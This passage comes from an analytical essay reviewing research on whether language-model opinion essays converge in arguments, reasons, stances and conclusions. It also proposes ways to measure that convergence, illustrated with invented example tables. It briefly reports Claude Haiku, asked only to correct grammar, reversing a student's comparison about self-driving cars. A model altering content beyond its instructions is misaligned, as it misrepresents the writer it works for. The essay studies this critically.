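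The 2,200 college admissions essays mentioned earlier, from Moon, Green and Kushlev's *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, provide some reassurance. No editor chose those applicants for their disagreement, and their essays still added new ideas faster than GPT-4's did. But applicants write about their own lives, which probably differ more than their opinions on hygiene do.

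Public discussions are closer to opinion writing. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split ordinary people's responses into separate claims and measured how many of those claims a model's answer covered. They found that models covered fewer perspectives once a user had revealed a belief. An essay study could also use public discussions as a baseline, although the people who choose to join them aren't a random sample.

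### Different reasons for the same claim

Writers can agree on a claim and defend it in different ways. To study this, Kim and colleagues selected 16 *Times* debates in which at least three people and the representative essays of all five models made the same main argument. This gave them 62 human essays and 80 question-only essays from the models. The two groups had similar numbers of supporting arguments, with an average of 4.6 in the human essays and 4.4 in the models' essays.

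The table shows the share of supporting arguments without a match in another essay from the same group. The last column counts only equivalent arguments as matches.

| Essays with the same main argument | Unique under the usual rule | Unique if only equivalent arguments match |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.0% | 94.9% |
| Five models, given only the question | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| Five models, asked for variety | 22.9% | 81.0% |
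| Five models, each writing as the same person | 6.8% | 56.4% |
| One model, writing as different people | 18.4% | 72.7% |

The models reused reasons more than people did under both rules, by 32 percentage points under the usual rule and 34 under the stricter one. But the share of the question-only models' supporting arguments that were unique varied from about a tenth to more than half, depending on the rule. The finding that models repeat reasons more than people do is therefore much more secure than the finding that only 9.1% of their reasons are unique.

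The 9.1% again comes from representative essays. The figure for models asked for variety is instead an average over every combination of one suitable essay per model. It is more than twice the 9.1%, but still well below the human figure of 41.0%.

The bottom two rows come from the "position-guided" essays, for which each model received a human writer's main argument, background and tone. These essays help address the objection that people give different reasons only because they have different jobs and lives. When the same model wrote as different people, its unique rate averaged 18.4%, ranging from 15.3% for GPT to 22.2% for Minimax. A short description of each person's background was not enough to produce human variety. It also did not increase the overlap between human and generated supporting arguments, which was 43.8% for question-only essays and 42.9% for position-guided ones.

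In *Boston Review*, 42.2% of human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 16.3% for models. Kim and colleagues had to relax the selection there because so few forums had a claim that both people and models defended. They took the most common main argument in each group, even if the two differed.

Generated essays on opposite sides of a question also shared more reasons than human essays did. Kim and colleagues compared essays that took a firm side in 26 yes-or-no debates, some written by humans and some by models asked for variety. When two human essays took opposite sides, an average of 6.5% of one essay's supporting arguments matched one in the other, compared with 12.7% for model essays. For example, two generated essays disagreed about applying Western child labour standards in developing countries, but both warned that bans can push children into more dangerous informal work.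 Most matches were related ideas rather than the same point. If only equivalent arguments count, the rates fall to 0.5% and 0.7%, which are too close to show a difference.

### Concrete and general reasons

Kim and colleagues also looked at the kinds of reasons models repeated, and found that people tended to name a specific case, cause or remedy, while models tended to give broad principles that could apply to many cases. In a debate about flood-prone coasts, one person cited Hurricane Sandy to show that governments had done too little to study and fund flood protection. On cybersecurity, one person recommended complex passwords and frequent software updates, while Minimax wrote that the harm from a breach extends far beyond the company responsible. Claude cited "research" on the reoffending rates of sex offenders without naming a study.

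The evidence for this contrast is weaker than the evidence for repetition. Gemini 3 Flash read two sets of supporting arguments, labelled A and B to hide which came from people, and had to name two to four recurring differences. One comparison used reasons that several essays shared, and only six debates had enough of these for both sets. Another used reasons that appeared in only one essay and covered all 16 debates. In a third analysis, Gemini looked for patterns in 26 larger groups of mostly AI-generated arguments, with no human set for comparison.

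A model told to find differences will find some, and Kim and colleagues don't report how many reasons were concrete and how many were general. Some of their examples are also debatable. They list DeepSeek's call for home visits to new mothers as a hedged generality, but it seems about as concrete as the separated bicycle lanes that a person proposed. The instructions may also have contributed to the vagueness, because they barred the models from citing sources published after the debate, and a vague reference to research is a safe way to comply. People who don't know who wrote each reason could rate how specific it is, so that the difference could be measured.

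### What errors by the judge could change

If models do give more general reasons, Gemini may also find matches more often. "The harm spreads to the public" and "society bears the cost" are easy to treat as the same reason, while two specific flood-protection projects are easy to tell apart. Some of the additional matches are real convergence, since vague reasons give a reader less variety, but others could be errors.

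Small errors add up because an argument counts as unique only if it matches none of the others it is compared with. If Gemini wrongly matched 5% of the pairs that differ, a unique main argument compared with four others would have about a 19% chance of being wrongly matched to at least one, and a unique supporting argument compared with ten others would have a 40% chance. Such errors would lower the uniqueness rates for both people and models. They would create a false gap only if Gemini made them more often for generated arguments, and Kim and colleagues don't report its accuracy separately for human and generated pairs.

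*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found related errors in other models asked to choose the better of two answers. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the verdicts by a small Qwen model and 14.7% of those by MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger judge. Majority votes among several judges helped less than one might expect because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Rating overlap is a different task, so these error rates don't apply directly to Gemini, but swapping the two arguments would be an easy way to check whether their order affects its ratings.

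Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic labels may be systematically biased. The most useful addition would be human labels for a few hundred pairs of supporting arguments, half from people and half from models. The main-argument gap is more reliable, because the researchers tested those labels and each argument is compared with far fewer others.

### Variety and quality

Even a perfectly measured unique rate would not show which essays are better. Kim and colleagues warn against using it to conclude that the human essays are more accurate or persuasive. An argument can be rare because it is original, or because it is weak or irrelevant, and five models may agree because the evidence favors one side.

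The missing human arguments vary in usefulness. Anyone deciding how to manage a crowded national park would want to consider higher entrance fees. An essay about finding grace in life's messiness may be worth reading, but it is less useful to someone deciding how often to wash their hands. Readers who don't know the source of each argument could judge whether it adds something worth considering, and researchers could then recompute the unique and recovery rates using only the arguments that pass. If most of the one-off human arguments failed, readers would lose much less from the models' narrower range than the gap between 65.3% and 3.4% suggests.

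## Claims and reasons that recur across questions

Kim and colleagues compared arguments two at a time, which works for a debate with a few dozen essays. A collection of a million answers has far too many pairs for that. Essays on different questions are also harder to compare, because researchers have to recognise the same reason when it is applied to a different subject. Recent work handles large collections well, but very little of it addresses this second problem.

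### Counting distinct claims in a large collection

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of claims so far in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, which they have since revised. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, including democracy, plastic waste and the Berlin Wall, using 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay on the topic. Each model answered every prompt both with and without relevant web text. The roughly 1.7 million responses contained 70 million claims, or about 41 each.

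Llama 3.1 70B split the responses into claims by reading three sentences at a time and listing every separate statement about the topic. An automatic judge gave the claims an average of 4.69 out of 5 for faithfulness to the original text. It also found about one missing claim for every four passages.

The next step was to group claims that mean the same thing. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" entails "the Berlin Wall fell in 1989", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the second leaves out the month. Two claims are equivalent only if each entails the other. By this strict standard, the two sentences about the Wall are different claims, so some of the variety in the results is added detail.

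Testing every pair of claims would take too long, so for each new claim the program used embeddings to find the six most similar earlier claims and tested only those. The claim joined an existing group if it and at least one claim in the group entailed each other. Otherwise it started a new group.

Grouping claims by embedding similarity alone works less well because contradictory sentences can have similar embeddings. Wright and colleagues give the example of one sentence that calls Claude Shannon the father of information theory and another that says he is not, which have a similarity of 0.94. When the researchers used embedding similarity alone, the judge's rating of the groups' coherence fell from 4.17 to 3.48 out of 5. The stricter method does miss some matches. In a test, 13.8% of the claims it left ungrouped belonged in a group.

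### The effective number and the coverage correction

Simply counting the groups would give a claim that a model makes once as much weight as one it makes a thousand times. Wright and colleagues therefore use the effective number, calculated from each group's share p of all the claims:

effective number = exp(−sum of p × ln p)

Suppose half of a model's claims about zoos are that zoos protect endangered species, a quarter are that they educate children, and a quarter are that cages are cruel. The sum in the formula is then −1.04, and the effective number is exp(1.04), or 2.83. It would be 3 if the three claims were equally common.

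The effective number also depends on what share of a model's ideas the sample includes. A thousand claims may include every idea that a repetitive model produces but only some of those that a more varied model produces. Comparing samples of that size would then understate the difference between the two models.

Coverage measures how complete a sample is. It is the estimated chance that the model's next claim would belong to a group already in the sample:

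coverage = 1 − (f₁ ÷ n) × [(n − 1)f₁ ÷ ((n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂)]

Here n is the number of claims, f₁ is the number of groups seen once and f₂ is the number seen twice. If a sample of 100 claims includes 20 groups seen once and 10 seen twice, the fraction in square brackets is 1,980 ÷ 2,000, or 0.99. Coverage is then 1 − 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.80, so about one in five further claims would belong to a group not yet seen.

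For each topic, Wright and colleagues found the model with the lowest coverage and randomly removed claims from the other samples until their coverage was equally low. The resulting numbers are useful for comparing models within the study, but they don't show how many claims a model could make in total.

### Web search, retrieval and model size

As a baseline, Wright and colleagues split the top 40 Google results for each topic into claims in the same way. Their statistical model gives these estimates of the average effective number per topic:

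| Source | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| Models answering from memory | 940 |
| Models supplied with web text | 1,596 |
| Web pages | 3,111 |

The most varied model, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, so the web pages were about 19% more varied. The true gap is probably larger, because the web page samples often had lower coverage than any model's. But the web pages are not a human baseline for essays, because many people wrote them for different purposes. Some may also have been AI-generated, since Wright and colleagues ran the searches in January 2026.

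Giving the models web text (retrieval) raised the effective number by about 70%. The gain was largest for countries whose topics had the most varied search results, with a correlation of 0.73 across 13 groups of topics, which suggests that the extra variety came from the retrieved pages. Text the models wrote from memory also leaned towards English-language sources. For five of the eight countries tested, it reflected the English Wikipedia significantly more than the local-language Wikipedia.

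Larger models made less varied claims. Compared with medium-sized models, small ones had an effective number of claims about 219 higher and large ones about 186 lower. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so give similar answers to different prompts about the same topic. Another possible explanation is that small models make more mistakes. The study didn't check whether claims were true, so three wrong dates for the same battle would count as three extra claims.

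These differences disappeared when the researchers measured the same responses by average embedding similarity, the method used in *Artificial Hivemind*. That measure showed no effect of retrieval or model size. Counting claims therefore detects variety that a single similarity score misses, including a rise in variety among most newer models.

### Why these counts can't find a reason used on many topics

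Wright and colleagues counted the claims on each topic separately, and pooling the topics wouldn't reveal a recurring reason. "Police should publish how they use facial recognition" and "hospitals should publish their waiting times" both appeal to transparency, but they would count as different claims because neither entails the other. A model could appeal to transparency on all 155 topics without lowering its effective number on any of them. Wright and colleagues also prompted Llama to keep only statements about the topic when splitting the text into claims, so a general remark such as "every policy has trade-offs" might not have been counted.

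In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) used a method closer to opinion writing, extracting only disputable judgments and leaving out facts and practical advice. But Yao also measured variety separately for each of 100 questions.

An earlier study, *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024), examined recurring justifications in six small models' responses to the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online political quiz. Some prompts asked for a short opinion piece or a blog post, and most told the model to write as a particular kind of person, such as someone on the far right. From about 70,000 free-text answers, the researchers extracted 584 "tropes", or justifications that recur in at least ten similar sentences. One example is that a just society ensures equal opportunities for all. Most tropes appeared in answers from at least two models.

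The same reason could support positions on schools, taxes, immigration and much else. But the researchers grouped sentences separately for each proposition and each side of it, because they thought the same justification was unlikely to serve two unrelated claims. Cross-topic convergence would consist of exactly such cases. The 584 tropes therefore measure repetition only among answers to the same question. The study also has no human baseline.

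### Taking the subject out of a reason

To find reasons that recur across topics, researchers can restate each reason without mentioning its topic, group similar restatements and count the topics each group covers. The table shows the first step for three invented essays, each giving two reasons.

| Question | Reason in the essay | Reason without its subject |
|---|---|---|
| Should buses have security cameras? | Passengers should know who watches the footage | Institutions should disclose how they use what they collect |
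| | Cameras helped a nearby city catch muggers | The measure has worked elsewhere |
| Should hospitals charge for parking? | Hospitals should publish how they spend the fees | Institutions should disclose how they use what they collect |
| | Commuters would fill a free car park | Free access lets others crowd out people in need |
| Should schools replace textbooks with tablets? | Parents should know what data the tablets record | Institutions should disclose how they use what they collect |
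| | Tablets break more often than books | The replacement is less reliable |

The six reasons form four groups. The appeal to disclosure appears in all three topics, and each of the other groups appears in only one. In real essays, restatements of the same reason would rarely match word for word, so a program could group them by testing whether they entail each other, as Wright and colleagues did with claims.

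The final step is to repeat this with human essays on the same questions, using equal numbers of essays and reasons per topic. If people also appealed to disclosure on all three topics, the questions might prompt that reason. If they did so only when writing about the cameras, the model's tendency to reuse that reason would be a more likely explanation, although a real test would need far more than three topics.

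Whoever restates the reasons should see them one at a time, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote them. A model that reads all six together may give similar reasons the same wording.

People reuse reasons across topics. Bilu, Gera and colleagues (2019), in *Argument Invention from First Principles*, listed 37 themes that debaters can apply to many subjects. One is that banning something creates a black market, which can be argued about both organ sales and pornography. The researchers matched the themes to 689 debate motions, and 87% of the motions fitted at least one theme. They then checked 184 recorded speeches by human debaters on matching motions. In 87% of the speeches, the debater made at least one of the listed claims, though usually only by implication.

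*Modeling Frames in Argumentation* (Ajjour, Alshomary and colleagues, 2019) provides another human baseline, using 12,326 arguments from a debating website that labels each argument by the aspect of the topic it concerns. The label "economics" appeared in 119 of 465 topics, or about a quarter, so finding economic arguments in a quarter of a model's essays would be unremarkable. About 80% of the labels appeared in only one topic, but this exaggerates how specific the arguments were, because the researchers kept labels such as "business" and "US business" separate.

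They also tried to find these groups automatically by deleting each topic's characteristic words and clustering what remained. The best version scored only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the labels. Removing topic words works well for finding repeated phrases, but recognising a repeated reason seems to require restating it.

### How too much abstraction creates convergence

The result depends heavily on how abstract the restatements are. If all six reasons in the table were restated as "the policy affects people's wellbeing", they would form one group covering every topic, and the effective number of reasons would fall from about 3.5 to 1, even though the essays hadn't changed.

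Appeals to balancing interests are especially easy to overcount when reasons are restated in general terms. For example, "The council must weigh residents' sleep against bar owners' income" becomes "the decision must weigh one group's interests against another's". Nearly every contested question involves competing interests, so careless restatement could make this reason seem present in almost any essay. It would be safer to count it only when the essay explicitly uses the need for balance to support its claim.

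Bilu and colleagues ran into the same problem. Three of their 37 themes were so general that they fitted a large share of motions. One was the claim that the current system works and changing it could do harm. Without those three, the share of speeches containing a listed claim fell from 87% to 62%. The black-market theme is more informative because it suits debates about some bans, such as one on pornography, but not others, such as one on breastfeeding in public.

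Argumentation schemes, which classify arguments by how the reason supports the conclusion, are often too broad to show whether two essays give the same reason. The philosopher Douglas Walton's taxonomy has 60 of them, according to the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022), and common ones in debates include arguments from example, consequences and expert opinion. "Tablets break more often than books" and "free parking would fill up with commuters" are both arguments from negative consequences, but few readers would call them the same reason. Schemes are better for measuring whether models favour certain kinds of argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, for instance, heavy users of language models relied more on statistics and expert opinion than people who wrote alone.

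A human baseline helps reveal overly broad categories, because they will cover most human essays too, but it can't fully correct the problem. For example, a person might describe one city's failed flood barrier while a model warns vaguely about poor planning. Restating both as "preparation prevents harm" hides the fact that the model's argument is more general, as models' supporting arguments tend to be.

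Reporting results at several levels of abstraction would therefore be sensible. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,307 specific values that Anthropic's Claude models expressed in conversations into 266 groups, then 26, then 5. Two of the five top-level categories contain more than half of everything Claude expressed, but categories this broad provide almost no evidence of whether it repeats itself. A gap between models and people at both middle levels would be much stronger evidence.

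### Measurements that do cross questions

Huang and colleagues also measured how evenly each value appeared across different tasks. Transparency was the most consistent, appearing in 17.4% of about 308,000 conversations that called for judgment. But they counted any value that Claude's behaviour showed, so transparency could include being open with a user about its own limits, which is different from arguing that a government should be more open.

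*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified models' explanations of six moral dilemmas by stage of moral development. Each model's mix of stages was nearly identical on every dilemma. But these stages are even broader categories than argumentation schemes, and two explanations at the same stage can give entirely different reasons.

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a direct measurement. The researchers had ten models judge 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and explain each judgment. A program extracted the values in the models' explanations and in the human comments. The researchers then merged 3,783 expressions into 60 values, such as autonomy and honesty. This merging largely removed the details of each dilemma.

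Across all the dilemmas, the ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Based on the published shares, the effective number of values was between about 12 and 18 for the models and between about 39 and 53 for people. Nine of the top ten values were the same for both, so the models mostly concentrated on values that people also mention most.

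This is good evidence that models draw on a narrower set of values across many situations. However, the Reddit users commented on the original posts, while the models received retellings by GPT-4o-mini that kept only the key elements. Some of the human variety may come from details that the retellings left out. A value is also much broader than a reason, since two people can appeal to autonomy for different purposes. Shares of mentions also don't show how many dilemmas each value appeared in.

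Recurring reasons seem to be the least measured part of the subject. No study appears to have counted how often models' opinion essays give the same reason on different questions and compared the results with human essays on those questions. Related methods are also new. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), which applies Walton's schemes to models' moral reasoning, reports no known earlier attempt to evaluate it that way.

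Much of the material for such a study already exists. Another team could take the supporting arguments that Kim and colleagues extracted, restate each one without mentioning its topic, and count how many debates it appears in.

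## Whether essays reach the same conclusions

Essays on one question can reach similar conclusions by taking the same side or by being equally firm about whichever side they take. Essays on unrelated questions can also end with the same kind of verdict, such as recommending a compromise on school uniforms, nuclear power and tipping. Only this last similarity is necessarily a form of convergence across topics.

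### Which side models take

Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, measured which side AI-written texts took, using requests people had made to chatbots. They started with 1.77 million opening messages from five public collections, picked out those about political issues, and grouped similar ones. They drew 212 issues from these groups, ranging from capitalism to the Yugoslav Wars. Annotators then made 3,916 templates by taking real requests for writing help and replacing the subject with a blank, as in "write a blog about ___".

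Each issue has three framings. The neutral one names the issue ("capitalism"), and the other two add a positive or negative view ("capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad"). Combining every issue, framing and template gives about 2.49 million prompts. The experiments used 1,000 of the templates, and each model answered every resulting prompt five times. Essays and papers are among the most common formats, but the templates also include stories, film scripts and raps, so the results cover more than opinion essays.

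The researchers placed each response on a five-point scale:

- 1: only favourable to the issue
- 2: mostly favourable, with a small mention of the other side
- 3: neutral or ambivalent
- 4: mostly unfavourable, with a small mention of the other side
- 5: only unfavourable

Refusals got a separate label. Two of the researchers labelled 500 responses by hand and disagreed on 14. They then tested 13 models as automatic judges and chose Llama 3.1 70B, which was also one of the models under study. It scored 0.77 out of 1 on macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight. The score rose to 0.88 when "only" and "mostly" counted as the same label. Llama almost never mistook a favourable text for an unfavourable one, so the results on which side a text takes are more reliable than the results on how firmly it takes that side.

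For each of the eight models, most responses to the neutral framing had the same label on at least 70% of issues, ranging from 156 of 212 issues for the smallest Llama to 180 for GPT-4o-mini. That label was often "neutral". Of GPT-4o-mini's 180 issues, 69 had mostly neutral responses and 111 had responses that mostly leaned the same way. GPT-4o-mini wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans, and was nearly always neutral about the ethics of abortion.

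The issues include 25 crimes and hateful ideologies, such as domestic violence and white supremacy, which few people would want a model to treat even-handedly. These don't account for the result, because even if the smallest Llama had a majority label on all 25, it would still have one on 131 of the other 187 issues, or 70%.

### How closely the models agree with one another

To compare two models, Röttger and colleagues used Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. For each label, let p be one model's share of responses, q the other's, and m the average of the two. Then

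divergence = ½ × [sum of p × log₂(p ÷ m)] + ½ × [sum of q × log₂(q ÷ m)]

The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if the models never use the same label.

Suppose that 60% of model A's texts on zoos are favourable and 40% are neutral, while model B's shares are the reverse. Each label then averages 50% across the two models. The first sum is 0.6 × log₂(1.2) + 0.4 × log₂(0.8) = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029. The second sum is the same, so the divergence is 0.029.

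The researchers computed the divergence for each issue and averaged it over all 212. The largest average for any pair of models was 0.02, and pairs from the same family averaged below 0.01. In the zoo example, a gap of about 17 percentage points, instead of 20, would give a divergence of 0.02. But two models could also average about 0.02 if they had identical label distributions on 208 issues and no labels in common on the other four.

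The models differed by far the most on internet restrictions in China and on China's political system. The largest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was often neutral about the restrictions and mostly favourable about the political system, while the other models were more critical of both.

Two models can have a low divergence even when their essays disagree. If each defended zoos in half of its essays and attacked them in the rest, their divergence would be 0, although two essays picked at random would take opposite sides half the time. Two large random samples of the same population would also have a divergence near 0. A claim of convergence between models needs both a low divergence, which shows that changing models makes little difference, and the majority labels, which show how one-sided each model is.

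IssueBench has no human essays, but it compares the models' positions on 20 issues with the answers American volunteers gave on a voting website. The score for each issue is the share in favour minus the share against, so 0 means an even split. On ten issues, the models were further to one side than the voters of either party. On the death penalty, for example, Democratic voters scored −0.04 and the models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. The gap is more striking because the models could write neutral texts, which would pull their scores towards 0, while visitors to the site had to answer yes or no. However, people who volunteer for such a site may not be typical voters.

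### Newer models and Swedish politics

Those eight models are from 2024 and long out of date. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to the Swedish election of September 2026. They combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from online voter guides, with 77 of the IssueBench templates in Swedish, and collected responses from six models in July and August.

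The table shows the number of proposals on which at least half of a model's responses to neutrally framed prompts had the same label.

| Model | Only or mostly supportive | Neutral | Total, out of 107 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 84 (78.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 70 (65.4%) |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 59 (55.1%) |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 53 (49.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 52 (48.6%) |
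| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 49 (45.8%) |

These models differ from one another much more visibly than the older ones did. GPT was neutral about most proposals, while Grok and DeepSeek usually supported them when they had a clear tendency. But the language, issues and automatic judge also changed, so it is impossible to tell whether models have become less alike since 2024.

No model opposed any proposal in most of its responses, even though the list includes both raising the tax on capital and lowering taxes in general. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. Bruinsma and colleagues give "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro" as an example of a neutral prompt, and a writer given it would naturally argue for the euro.

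The results on gender show the same problem. On a scale from −2 (complete opposition) to 2 (complete support), the five models other than Grok averaged 0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and 0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, although few people who want one of these changes want the other. In both cases the models mostly went along with the request. Grok's positions were consistent with each other, with scores of −0.46 on the third gender and 1.92 on repeal.

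The wording matters less when comparing which proposals each model supported more strongly, because it pushes all six models in the same direction. Bruinsma and colleagues correlated the models' scores across the 107 proposals. Five of the six models ranked the proposals similarly, each with an average correlation with the others between 0.77 and 0.82. Grok's average was 0.63, and it was more supportive of deportation, prison sentences for children and a public ban on burqas. The stance labels need more checking because the researchers had not finished comparing them with human judgments.

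### How firmly essays take a side

Kim and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash to label the stances of essays in the 97 *New York Times* debates that had two clear sides. The model first wrote down what supporting and opposing each proposition would mean, then labelled each essay as strong or weak support, strong or weak opposition, or neutral.

| Stance | People | Models, given only the question |
|---|---|---|
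| Supports the proposition | 49.7% | 56.1% |
| Opposes it | 43.1% | 34.5% |
| Neutral | 7.2% | 9.4% |
| Takes either side strongly | 76.1% | 63.4% |
| Takes either side weakly | 16.7% | 27.2% |

The last row, which follows from the others, shows that the models were only slightly more likely than people to avoid taking a side. The main difference is that the models more often took a side weakly.

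Asking for varied essays lowered the share in support to 49.6%, almost exactly the human figure, but raised the share of strong stances only to 66.4%. A model told to vary its position can apparently switch sides more easily than it can take a strong stance.

To test these labels, one researcher labelled 20 essays and agreed with Gemini on 70% of them. With so few essays, the true agreement rate could easily be 50% or 85%, and strong and weak stances are probably the hardest to tell apart. The editors' choice of writers may also have made the human essays unusually firm.

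The table doesn't show whether essays on the same debate agree. If the models split 56.1% to 34.5% in every debate, two of their essays on the same debate would take the same side about 43% of the time. The human shares would give the same figure. But the models could also have these overall shares if they were unanimous in every debate, supporting the proposition in some and opposing it in others. Computing how often two essays on the same debate take the same side, for people and for models, would show how much each group agrees.

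### Neutral essays about money and happiness

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports an experiment on how a model's help affects a writer's stance. The researchers recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?". They randomly assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o-mini, to use as they liked. In the second group, 27 people used the model heavily, 16 used it only lightly, for instance to look something up, and 12 didn't use it to write at all. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each essay's answer as yes, no or neutral.

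The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 17% or from 42% to 71%. The reported test result (t = −2.439) fits the second case much better, assuming the test was a simple comparison of those shares. If so, neutral answers were already common among people writing alone, which isn't surprising for a question that is easy to answer with "up to a point".

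The larger problem is that the participants chose how much to use the model. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* divides them into light and heavy users before analysing the essays, which prevents the researchers from choosing the groups to suit the result. But people who had no strong opinion about money, or didn't care much about the task, may have been more likely to let the model write, and they might have written neutral essays anyway. Comparing all 55 people who had access with the 45 who didn't would avoid this problem, though any effect would look smaller. The experiment also used only one question, so it can't show whether the model makes essays on other subjects more neutral.

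The same paper includes examples of models changing a conclusion while editing. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edited passage still concluded that America wasn't ready, which no longer followed from the comparison. The paper describes a general shift towards support for self-driving cars across the 86 essays, but it doesn't count how many conclusions changed.

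### Firmer essays when the writer supplies the opinion

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect on firmness in a much larger experiment. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals. For each proposal, Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT wrote another version from the person's rating of the proposal, list of reasons or finished paragraph, and the person could edit it. About 10,000 readers then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they had been written.

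Readers thought writers held more extreme opinions when a model had helped (by 4.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100) and were more confident (by 7.8 points). This result differs from the other two, probably because all three models were told, at least in outline, what to argue. A model can argue forcefully for an opinion it is given, but seems to choose a side cautiously when it receives only a question. The measures also differ, and a confident tone can make an essay seem firm to a reader even if its position is moderate.

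Older models hedged even when told to take a side. When the IssueBench prompts asked for a favourable text, GPT-4o-mini usually wrote one that also mentioned the other side on 77 of the 212 issues. When asked for an unfavourable text, it usually argued against the issue but mentioned the other side on 86. This doesn't necessarily contradict the readers' impressions, since a writer can concede a point and still sound very sure.

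The British experiment also found convergence in how confident the writers seemed. With a model's help, confidence ratings rose by about 18 points for people whose own paragraphs sounded unsure, but by fewer than 3 for those who already sounded confident. The standard deviation of the ratings fell from 24.1 to 20.5. Someone who read only the assisted versions would have more trouble telling which writers had doubts.

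### The same ending for every question

None of these studies compares how essays on different questions end. The closest result is that most of GPT's responses were labelled neutral on 77 of the 107 Swedish proposals, which cover subjects including defence, dental care and wolf hunting. But some of the templates asked for an explanation or a set of notes, where neutrality is appropriate, and the study has no human texts for comparison. The label also describes the whole response, so an essay that mostly weighs both sides could be labelled neutral even if it ends with a firm verdict.

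To measure endings directly, coders would sort the final paragraph of each essay into a few categories. A compromise gives each side part of what it wants. A call for regulation is a proposal that an authority set or enforce rules, and a call for more research postpones the decision until there is better evidence. A firm verdict answers the question without important conditions. Coders also need an "other" category for endings such as an anecdote or an open question.

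Some endings fit two categories. "Parliament must ban leaf blowers now" is both a firm verdict and a call for regulation. Coders could use a fixed order of priority, but recording the recommended action and the firmness separately loses less information. Two people should code a sample independently, without knowing which essays came from models, because the researchers who labelled paragraph roles in the *Times* essays often disagreed. A generated essay's tidy final paragraph can also easily look like a compromise or a proposal.

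The invented shares below come from 100 questions, with one human essay and one generated essay on each.

| Ending | Model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 40% | 12% |
| Call for regulation | 25% | 15% |
| Call for more research | 10% | 3% |
| Firm yes | 10% | 28% |
| Firm no | 5% | 27% |
| Other | 10% | 15% |

Squaring each category's share and adding the results gives roughly the chance that two essays on different questions end the same way. Without the "other" category, whose endings have nothing in common, the chance is about 25% for the model and 19% for people. Merging "firm yes" and "firm no" into one category barely changes the model's figure, which becomes 26%, but raises the human figure to 34%. The same essays then make people look more repetitive than the model. Researchers should therefore choose the categories before seeing the results and report the whole distribution,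 not just one score.

The questions also influence the endings. A debate about whether the government should control the price of medicines will produce calls for regulation from almost anyone. For each question, researchers should therefore subtract the share of human essays with each ending from the share of model essays with that ending, then average the differences across questions. Several essays per question would make those shares more precise, but the margin of error should still reflect the number of questions, since even 1,000 essays may cover only ten.

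Questions where people rarely use a model's most common ending would be the most informative. Models tend to move quickly from support to a proposal, which suggests that their essays would often end with calls for action. But a proposal can be a compromise, a regulation or a call for research, and paragraph roles alone aren't enough to determine which.

### When agreement is justified

Essays should agree on some questions. Every competent essay on whether the Holocaust happened should conclude that it did, and a collection that included a denial for the sake of variety would be worse. The same goes for moral questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether domestic violence is acceptable. Röttger and colleagues make this point about their benchmark, which measures whether a model has a consistent stance but not whether it should have one.

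Essays don't always need to reach a range of conclusions when the public disagrees. If people are evenly split on a factual question that the evidence has answered, essays that copied the split would misinform readers. Most policy questions combine facts with values. Essays on a carbon tax should probably agree that burning coal warms the planet, but they can reasonably disagree about how much today's taxpayers should give up for people who will live a century from now. If essays from five models all support the tax, a reader would need to know whether they agree only on the science or also on that trade-off.

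Whether neutrality is appropriate also depends on the request. Someone who asks for an explanation of the abortion debate may want a neutral text, and it would be a sign of good behaviour if all models provided one. But if the user asks for an opinion essay, they want a position and the best case for it, though that position can be a compromise with good evidence behind it.

Researchers could test whether a model's conclusions follow the evidence by changing the evidence. They could ask for essays on whether a town should build a flood barrier, and supply figures showing that it would save ten times its cost. They would then repeat the request with figures showing that it would cost ten times what it saved. A writer who follows the evidence should recommend building the barrier in the first case but not in the second. If the model recommends a smaller barrier and further consultation both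 times, it is being moderate out of habit rather than because of the figures.

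## Why models converge, and whether newer models converge more

Explanations for convergence differ mainly in which stage of training is supposed to cause it. Pretraining could make one answer much more likely than the rest, fine-tuning could teach a narrow way of responding, and preference training could reward familiar answers. More than one of these explanations could be true, so researchers compare versions of the same model saved after each stage.

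### What a model already favours after pretraining

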